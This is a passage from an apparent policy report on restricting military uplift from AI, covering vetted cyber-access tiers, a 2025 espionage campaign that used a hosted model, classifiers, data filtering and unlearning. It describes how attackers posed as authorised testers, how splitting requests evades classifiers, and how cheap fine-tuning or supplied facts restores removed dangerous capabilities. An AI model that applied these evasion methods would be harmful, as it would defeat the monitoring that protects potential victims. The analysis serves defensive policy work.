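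In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The Mozilla comparison doesn't settle this, since it involves two of Anthropic's own models. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal practice, but it means outsiders can't check the company's claims until the patches arrive.

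The delay also matters militarily. Anthropic had reported 455 serious flaws for which it knew of no patch, and was preparing to report another 827. A foreign intelligence service that stole the details of those 1,282 flaws would get some of the model's benefit without using it. Restricting access to a model keeps its new discoveries from attackers, but defenders don't benefit from them until someone repairs the software.

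### Who gets access

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose them mainly by how much harm an attack on their software could cause. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a few Indian organisations were among them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO also received access, which would mean that a military alliance had access to a programme for defending critical software from the programme's third month.

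Choosing participants by scale makes sense when there are few places, since a repair at Microsoft protects everyone who uses Windows. But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and by June it had admitted about 200 organisations. A regional water company with half a million customers would have had little chance of getting in.

OpenAI, by contrast, said it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and preferred objective checks it could automate, such as proof of identity. In April it was expanding its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Participants could use the models only on systems they owned or had permission to test. In June OpenAI still barred approved users from reselling access or building it into products for customers, and paying for a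 contract did not guarantee a place in the programme.

By October the two companies' approaches looked more alike. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, and the organisations in Project Glasswing moved to the highest.

| Tier | Who it is for | What it unlocks | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Photo ID or business registration |
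| Red Team Access | Up to 75 users in a team that attacks systems with permission | Penetration testing and developing attacks on known flaws | Proof of past work or accreditation, and stricter account security |
| Specialized Access | Up to 25 users testing systems such as power grids or interbank transfers | The riskiest authorised tests | Review together with the US government |

Anthropic aims to decide on first-tier applications in two days and second-tier applications in two weeks, though heavy demand has delayed the second. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to check for misuse, and it forbids extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data in every tier. Individuals can't apply for the two upper tiers, so a skilled researcher working alone has to join or found an organisation first.

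OpenAI has measured how much its tiers change. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels, called Blue and Red. Blue removes the filters around its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for ordinary defensive work. Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI gave both models a set of advanced requests, such as ones about getting around a login system:

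| Model and access | Advanced requests it answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous Red model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Someone who deceived OpenAI into granting Blue access would still get almost no help with the requests in this test, so the difficult decision is whom to admit to Red. The percentages measure how often the models agree to answer, and are little evidence of whether the answers work. The general model did better than the Red model on one standard test of turning a browser flaw into an attack. Much of the dangerous ability therefore exists in the public model too, and keeping it from attackers depends on the model continuing to refuse their requests.

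Those refusals also hinder honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models frequently refused many defenders' requests. In August OpenAI also began to let companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into their products, which it had forbidden ordinary members to do in June. That spreads the benefit to customers who would never pass the vetting themselves, but it also helps the companies OpenAI chooses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage, alongside talent and data. A new security firm with good engineers may still lose customers to a rival with better access.

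OpenAI has continued to offer some models widely and restrict others. In September, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the United States and abroad. In November, OpenAI released a stronger model that it had trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets, as described in its *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first.

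### The 2025 espionage campaign

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a good test of structured access, because the attackers used a hosted model and pretended to be defenders. Their roughly thirty targets were in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. It spent about ten days tracing the full extent, closing accounts as it found them, and warned affected organisations and the authorities. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the group's tools were unsophisticated and that what was new was how it coordinated them and how much it attempted. That volume probably made the campaign easier to notice. A single request to test a server looks much the same whether it comes from an honest tester or a spy, but a few accounts probing banks, chemical companies and government agencies at the same time look suspicious.

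Monitoring therefore stopped the campaign, but only after a few intrusions had succeeded. One case cannot show how many other campaigns Anthropic missed. A group that attacked three organisations a month through unconnected accounts would have produced a much weaker signal. Still, if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider could have noticed the campaign.

Vetting would have made the deception harder. The group used ordinary accounts, which were easy to replace. To get Red Team Access under the October 2026 rules, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A state could produce all of these. But each time Anthropic closed such an account, the state would lose a front company that had taken at least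 a year to prepare, and investigators would have names and documents to follow.

Intelligence services might find it easier to take over the account of a real security firm. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their login rules partly for this reason. OpenAI has required individual members to use physical security keys since September, and Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to use phishing-resistant login methods.

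The group's central lie was that it had permission to test its targets. Anthropic now requires in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This again relies on the applicant's word, but a provider could check with the target. For example, it could give the tester a code that the target's administrator must publish on the target's website, as companies that issue website certificates already do. The group would then have had to persuade about thirty organisations that had never heard of it to publish codes.

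Checking permission in this way would be an unusually good signal, because permission is what makes the work legitimate and the check doesn't depend on the user's nationality or documents. It wouldn't suit all security work, because a researcher looking for flaws in a published program has no single owner to ask, and some companies want to keep tests secret from most of their staff. It also wouldn't stop an army from using the model to defend itself.

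Another approach is to give users results without letting them direct the model. In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and lists flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because the user can't ask the model to develop an attack. A group like the one in 2025 could not have used such a product to break into thirty networks.

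The remaining risk is that the list of flaws could help an attacker. Anthropic intends the product for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code into a private project. A customer who submitted someone else's program could learn where it was weak, and a skilled team could then work out how to exploit the flaws. A provider could reduce this risk by comparing submitted code with public projects and also sending any serious findings to their maintainers.

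### Sharing benefits with poorer countries

Most of the organisations in these programmes are large or technically skilled. Benefit sharing is the attempt to spread AI's gains to countries that have few such organisations, few chips and little money. GovAI's report gives three reasons for it: to support growth and development, to give poorer countries more control over their own technology, and to serve diplomatic aims such as winning partners for international agreements.

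These aims favour different forms of access. A government that mainly wants better clinics can use a hosted model that a foreign company runs. If it wants control over its technology, it needs computing power, trained engineers and a model it can keep. These would also be more useful to its army, which could use the same chips without any outsider seeing what it asked the model.

Sharing money provides the least AI-specific military uplift. A share of AI companies' profits does not itself improve an army's drones or plans, although a government that receives money for schools can move some of its own budget to weapons. Money also lets a country buy what it needs most, which may be electricity or nurses. The obstacle is political, because no AI company or government has yet agreed to share profits on a scale that would matter to a poor country's economy.

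Finished results are the next safest to share, and some are very valuable. A forecast that warns farmers of a flood, or a repaired flaw in software that clinics use, helps people who have never heard of the model that produced it. The drawback is that the provider chooses which problems to work on, so even a well-intentioned laboratory in California may put more effort into the diseases that kill people there.

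### AlphaFold Server

A scientific service lets users work on their own problems within one subject. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs opened AlphaFold Server in May 2024. The server predicts a protein's shape and how the protein fits together with other molecules, such as DNA. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, so biologists need to know it to understand diseases and design drugs. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years of work with expensive equipment.

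A biologist in Nairobi who studies a malaria parasite can enter a protein's sequence into an online service and usually get a prediction of its shape within minutes, free of charge. She needs only a browser and an internet connection, not her own chips. The same service can't help a military officer plan a fuel delivery or repair a drone. The main security concern is work on toxins or pathogens, where a predicted shape is at most one small step towards a weapon. Because the service receives every sequence, its operator could screen for dangerous ones.

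Each user could originally run only ten predictions a day, for non-commercial research, and had to choose small molecules from a fixed menu. Scientists therefore couldn't test how a protein would bind a new drug candidate, a use that was commercially valuable to Isomorphic Labs. More than a thousand researchers signed a letter criticising the decision to publish the accompanying paper without the program's code. Researchers lost some of the benefit because the restrictions protected a business, an aim that a provider can easily combine with protecting the public.

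The limits did not last long. In November 2024 Google DeepMind published the code and began to give academic researchers the weights on request. That month, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a similar model that anyone could download and use commercially. A state laboratory could then make predictions without any operator seeing them. The server still helps people who lack the equipment or skill to run a model themselves, but its limits no longer do much to restrict people who have both.

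An earlier version of AlphaFold also produced more than 200 million predicted protein structures, which anyone can download from a public database. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that over three million researchers in more than 190 countries had used AlphaFold, including more than a million in low- and middle-income countries. These figures measure use, not benefit, since a laboratory may lack the money to turn a structure into a treatment. But few other ways of sharing AI have reached so many poor countries while being of so little use to their armies.

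AlphaFold is close to an ideal case, because its subject is narrow and mostly civilian. Much of what a poor country might want from AI is less specialised, such as lessons in a local language, advice for a nurse without a doctor nearby, or help drafting a law. These tasks need a general model, and a model that does them well can also do an army's paperwork.

Possible military use is a weak reason to withhold a filtered general model from most poor countries. Their armies can already download an open-weight model for translation or supply planning, so a hosted one adds little uplift. People who can't run a model themselves gain the most from the hosted version. The reason to withhold is stronger for abilities that open models lack, such as the most advanced hacking, and for countries from which a rival is likely to obtain access. In those cases, a provider could offer the general model widely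 but limit the sensitive abilities to vetted users or share only finished results.

If the aim is to limit military uplift, computing power should be the last thing to share, though it gives recipients the most independence. A regional data centre run jointly by several countries might be a reasonable compromise. Its members would not depend entirely on a foreign company, and each would have some reason to watch what the others' armies ran there.

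### Dependence and the power to withdraw access

The most serious objection to structured access is that the provider's power to cut off attackers, which makes this approach safer, also lets it cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its security programme "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its rules. A hospital network that lost its account through a false alarm would have to persuade the company that made the mistake to restore it.

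Governments can make the company do the same to whole countries. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and public bodies in allied states lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 without warning, and that their contracts gave them no remedy. The order that cut them off ended quickly. But a government that relied on a hosted model to run its tax system could face a hard choice if the supplier's government threatened another order during a trade dispute.

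Dependence can also serve a good purpose. The threat to cut off Taiwan's reactor fuel helped end its weapons programme, and the IAEA's technical aid gives members something to lose. If a country used hosted AI to prepare an invasion, many people would want the supplier to be able to cut off access. But the supplier's government could use the same threat to enforce any demand, and a customer can't know in advance what those demands will be. A poor country with only one supplier would have almost no way to resist a bad demand.

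It can't realistically avoid this by training its own leading model, because the cost of doing so has been growing two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several partial measures instead:

- negotiated guarantees of access
- national control over the computers that run models
- open-weight models as a fallback
- capacity shared within a region
- investment in skilled people and basic security

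An open-weight fallback is affordable for many governments. Sixteen H200 chips, enough to run Kimi K3, would cost about $480,000 at $30,000 each, plus electricity and staff. Smaller models need much less hardware. For routine work, the fallback may be nearly as good as a hosted model, and a government that has tested it can more easily refuse an unreasonable demand from its supplier. It is weaker for cyber defence, where the newest models find flaws that open ones miss. It also gives the country's army a model that no outsider can monitor, so a supplier that uses its power carelessly may end up with less control.

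Guarantees could preserve more of the supplier's control. A contract could list the reasons for suspending service, require notice except in an emergency, and let an independent panel review the decision within days. It could also require the supplier to close the accounts involved in misuse before cutting off an entire ministry or country. These terms would have given foreign customers a remedy in June, but a company can't promise to disobey its own government, so a stronger guarantee would have to come from that government.

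Nuclear suppliers faced the same complaint and built a reserve. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, for members that lose their normal supply for reasons other than breaking their safeguards agreements. In a comparable arrangement for AI, providers in several countries might agree to take over one another's civilian customers. At least one provider would have to be outside the United States, since a single order from Washington could otherwise stop them all. Switching would also be harder than with uranium, which is much the same from any supplier, because a ministry that changed models would have to test its systems again.

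Users who lose access to an AI system can generally keep the results they already have. A clinic keeps a software repair after the account used to make it closes, and a biologist can keep a downloaded protein structure indefinitely. Both still need the provider for the next repair or structure.

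## Blocking or removing particular capabilities

To reserve a sensitive ability for vetted users, an AI company must be able to separate that ability from the rest of the model. It can screen requests and answers, keep certain text out of the training data, or train the finished model further to remove its knowledge of a subject, which researchers call unlearning. These methods work best when the dangerous task depends on knowledge that few other tasks need.

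### Which military tasks need special knowledge

Military tasks differ greatly in this respect. The table pairs a civilian request with a nearly identical military one for each of three groups.

| Military task | Civilian request | Military request |
|---|---|---|
| Designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | How do engineers calculate whether a reactor core will sustain a chain reaction? | How do engineers calculate whether a bomb core will sustain a chain reaction? |
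| Cyber attack and defence | Find the flaws in our hospital's login server and show which ones an intruder could exploit. | Find the flaws in this foreign ministry's login server and show which ones an intruder could exploit. |
| Planning, logistics, software, translation and intelligence analysis | Read these 200 field reports and list every damaged bridge (from an aid agency). | Read these 200 field reports and list every damaged bridge (from an army). |

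The two nuclear questions start from the same physics, but a full answer about bombs also requires facts about explosives and metals that a power company never uses. An AI company can withhold those facts without disappointing many honest customers. The overlap is larger in biology. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, point out that much of the knowledge needed to make vaccines also helps in developing biological weapons.

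In cybersecurity, testing a server's defences and attacking it require nearly the same skills and differ mainly in whether the server's owner has given permission. Similarly, removing a model's ability to summarise reports would make it less useful to aid agencies as well as armies.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Deep Ignorance* that developers can remove precise scientific knowledge because a model learns it from a small part of its training text. A model learns to summarise and plan from a vast range of text, so developers can't remove those abilities by leaving out a small part.

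How much military uplift these methods prevent depends on who is using the model, even for weapons design. An established nuclear power employs people who know far more about warheads than they could learn from a public model. Blocking nuclear knowledge mainly hinders states that are just starting a weapons programme and terrorist groups.

### Classifiers

To build a classifier, a developer decides what counts as dangerous and collects examples of dangerous and harmless conversations. The developer uses these to train or instruct the classifier, which then scores each new conversation. If the score passes a set limit, the developer can block the answer or send the conversation for review.

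In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the classifier as a way to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets. The agency's staff had spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude, and then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that could be shared outside the government. Anthropic turned that list into the classifier.

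Testing the classifier was difficult because the agency couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. So they generated artificial requests, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the agency confirmed which ones were dangerous.

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous requests, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all requests correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test requests were dangerous. If there were 300 in total, roughly 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms on 80 harmless requests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6%.

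Even a small false-alarm rate matters because most real conversations about nuclear weapons are harmless. If one in a thousand were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about ten false alarms for each dangerous conversation it caught.

Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately suspicious requests from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for real users. Users probably lost little benefit at this stage, because the company was using the classifier to monitor conversations.

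A user can also split harmful work into parts that each look harmless. A classifier that judges each request separately must either let the parts through or block a great deal of innocent work. Reviewing a customer's conversations together helps, but only if the customer sends them all to the same provider from accounts it can connect. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes a related "daisy-chain" problem, in which one AI tool's output becomes another's input. Someone who assesses each tool alone can miss what a user could do by combining them.

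Classifiers also work only if the provider runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifier out, so a developer that publishes its weights has to change the model itself.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove text about a dangerous subject before training begins, so that the model never learns the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

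The researchers first listed terms associated with biological threats. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the strictest version, the researchers removed the rest. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check these remaining documents for the last stage of training and put back those it labeled harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

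The researchers then tested the models on biology relevant to weapons, using questions that were not hazardous in themselves. When the models couldn't compare a list of possible answers, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The filtered models were also fairly hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and the models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps. Attackers usually need no more than a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training.

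This is still cheap in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the text may be harder to obtain than the computers. The project that produced their biology text and similar material on other weapons cost more than $200,000. That might stop an amateur but is trivial for a government, whose weapons laboratories may also have their own secret documents.

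Supplying the missing facts in the request is even easier than retraining. The filtered models answered well when each question came with a relevant scientific abstract, because filtering had removed the knowledge but left the ability to read and reason about it. A weapons laboratory could therefore connect a filtered model to its own library.

O'Brien and colleagues could prevent this with circuit breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts how a model processes harmful text. But none of their defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts. They also suggested that providers of hosted models could make use of this weakness by giving everyone the filtered model and letting only vetted users connect it to a restricted library.

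Removing whole documents can discard a lot of unrelated text, because a long article on hospital management may contain only a few paragraphs of medicine. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology.

The largest model trained with medical tokens (words or parts of words) filtered out had 1.8 billion parameters. It predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. It scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects, including biology. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training an ordinary model with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both methods became more effective as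 the models grew.

These results are impressive, but leading models are far larger and may be better at working out missing facts from related ones. Developers also have to label their data correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that when labels are unreliable, developers must either leave in some dangerous text or remove more and lose useful material with it.

### The viruses left out of Evo 2

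Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from all the main branches of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, because they didn't want to publish a model that could help someone design a dangerous human virus.

The filter had the intended effect at first. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues found in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model predicted the DNA of the excluded viruses poorly. Its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses also did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in laboratory tests.

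Black and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, excluding the virus that causes COVID-19. They tested whether the model could now recognise which mutations help that virus escape antibodies, using a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Evo 2 as published | About 0.5 |
| Evo 2 after fine-tuning | 0.59 |
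| EVEscape, a specialised tool | 0.8 |

Fine-tuning therefore restored only a little ability. Someone who wanted to predict these mutations would do better with EVEscape, so the restored model adds little uplift on this task. Black and colleagues may have underestimated what fine-tuning can do, because they had to shorten the stretches of DNA the model could read at once. They also point out that weakening such models on viruses may slow vaccine design, which would be especially harmful during an epidemic.

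Leaving out a single virus would offer even less protection. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2 learned to predict a species missing from the fine-tuning data after less than an hour of training on one H100. The data did include closely related species, so a useful filter has to cover whole groups of related viruses.

Black and colleagues had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had returned. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training protein models with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They tested how closely the models' predictions about mutations matched laboratory measurements.

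For the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.124 on 31 sets of viral measurements and barely changed it on 186 non-viral sets. The separation is less clean than it looks, because most of the loss came from retroviruses (the family that includes HIV), which the unfiltered models predicted best. The loss was only 0.018 for the influenza family, where the unfiltered model had little advantage for filtering to remove.

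Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability for less than $80. Larger models cost more to restore, so the method might offer real protection for much larger ones. For models like these, Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control who gets the model or the data. Data on known viruses would be hard to control because most of their sequences are already public. Users can therefore restore the ability the developer removed, much as correction stations restored the accuracy of degraded civilian GPS.

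GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly argues that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. Retraining a biology model has historically taken time and skill, but AI agents that write and run code are likely to make it easier.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it takes much less computation than filtering the data and training again. In one common method, called RMU, the developer trains the model a little further on text about the dangerous subject and on ordinary text. This training pushes the model's internal response to the dangerous text towards a random pattern while keeping its response to the ordinary text the same. Afterwards the model does badly on questions about the dangerous subject.

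In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared this method with several others, again using medicine as the substitute. They also tried suppressing the subject during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

The table gives the results for models of about one billion parameters. A higher loss means the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. The last column shows how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model does.

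| Method | Added loss on medical questions | Added loss on biology questions | Text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing individual tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

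Before the attack, unlearning appears to be the most effective method. But an attacker needs only about 1.5 times as much text to undo it as to undo document removal alone, so a developer who tested only the finished model would probably choose the wrong method. Unlearning also did the most damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to the removed material that the researchers wanted to keep.

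In the largest model Glarou and Jaggi tested, suppression applied during training took 2.09 million tokens of text to undo, 20 times as much as document removal. That is still only roughly the length of 16 novels, or about 0.01% of the model's training text. In the smallest model, suppression took three times as much text to undo as document removal. If this advantage kept growing with model size, suppression could be a serious obstacle in leading models, but Kimi K3 has about 2,700 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, so the trend may not extend that far.

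*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues more generally that a model containing no information from a dangerous set of documents may still learn their contents quickly. It may know related subjects, and its parameters may be arranged in a way that makes further training efficient. A developer therefore can't show that a safeguard will last just by showing that the information is gone.

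### Models with removable parts

Roland and colleagues tried to make knowledge easier to remove by storing it in separate parts of a model. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with extra modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Training on virology text always updated the virology module, but updated the shared core only about half the time. Deleting the module removed much of what the model had learned about virology.

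A single training run could produce five versions of the model, one with only the core and four that each add a different module. These behaved much like five models trained separately on filtered data, but took about a fifth of the training compute. A company could publish the core and host the version with the virology module for vetted vaccine researchers.

The deleted knowledge was about as hard to restore as knowledge removed by filtering, and harder to restore than knowledge removed by unlearning. But the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text, and Roland and colleagues expect that a better-equipped attacker would recover some of the knowledge. A related method in *Beyond Data Filtering* also confines knowledge of a subject to part of the model, and works better than ordinary filtering when developers have mislabelled some of the text.

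The cybersecurity result is less useful than it sounds, because that module was trained on research papers and the researchers measured how well the model predicted such papers. The ability to find flaws in a program probably comes largely from training on code, and what the model learned from code stayed in the core. A developer could hardly remove that ability without also making the model worse at fixing programs.

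### Testing for weaponisable tasks

Gupta and Reddie propose that governments decide which AI systems to control by testing what the systems can do. They would count a system as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict. They would also count a system that could readily help someone do either. A crop-monitoring model would not count if it needed substantial retraining to find military targets, even though an army might one day adapt it.

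They suggest tests in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, and military functions such as recognising targets or coordinating drones. Each test would specify the data, the measure of success, the operating conditions and the hardware. A cyber test, for example, would measure how often and how quickly a model produced a working attack on a program on an isolated computer. A targeting test would check whether a system still found its targets when its sensors were damaged or an enemy was jamming them.

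The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would design the tests, and a public research facility would run them on isolated computers. Chip makers would have to provide new hardware for testing before they could export it, and owners of large data sets would have to supply samples. If the tests showed that a dangerous task needed only mid-range chips, Commerce would change its export thresholds to match.

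Tests for particular capabilities could catch a small model that guides drones, which a limit on training compute would miss. But a government may be unable to control a dangerous ability even after finding it. The small processors that run AI on Ukrainian drones also suit warehouse robots and farm machinery. An accurate test might show that a weapon runs on hardware too common to license, as ordinary computers became in the 1990s.

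The tests would also be hard to apply to office work. Gupta and Reddie's definition covers logistics and intelligence analysis when they give one side an asymmetric advantage, but excludes routine commercial efficiency. A limit on how well a model may schedule deliveries would affect supermarkets as much as armies. Tests are more promising for weapons design, where civilians would lose less from restricting a model that failed.

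Someone also has to decide what the tests measure. AI companies could press for tests that their own products pass and their rivals' fail. Gupta and Reddie want the evaluators to be independent of the companies, with a role for outside researchers and civil society. They acknowledge that developers may train their systems to do well on the tests, and that companies with better access to a central testing facility could gain an advantage. The Commerce Department would also have a conflict of interest, because it promotes American exports.

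Poor tests could lead evaluators to mistake safe models for dangerous ones, or the reverse. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used set of four-option questions about biological threats, where random guessing would score 25%. They had to discard many questions to measure real knowledge. Gupta and Reddie add that a model may correctly state facts about a weapon without being able to design one.

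Failing a test doesn't prove that a model is harmless either. Black and colleagues call for tests sensitive enough to rule out a particular harm with reasonable confidence. Such tests would miss fewer dangerous models, but would probably also block more harmless ones.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find these mistakes, since a company can't easily challenge a test it isn't allowed to see. But a rival could learn from a detailed test of weapons design which problems matter most. Gupta and Reddie suggest publishing how the tests work and their overall results, with narrow exceptions for security. The nuclear classifier shows how a company and a government agency can cooperate without exchanging all their secrets, but outsiders still have to trust the agency's judgement of which requests are dangerous.

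Delays in testing are a bigger problem for models than for chips. Officials can hold a shipment of chips until the tests are finished, but neither the British nor the American government could have ordered Kimi K3's Chinese developer to wait for its evaluators before releasing the weights.

A model can gain abilities after it passes an evaluation, when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to other tools. For an open-weight model, evaluators should therefore measure what it can do after someone has tried hard to restore the capabilities the developer removed. On that measure, the filtered protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained would score almost as high as the unfiltered ones.
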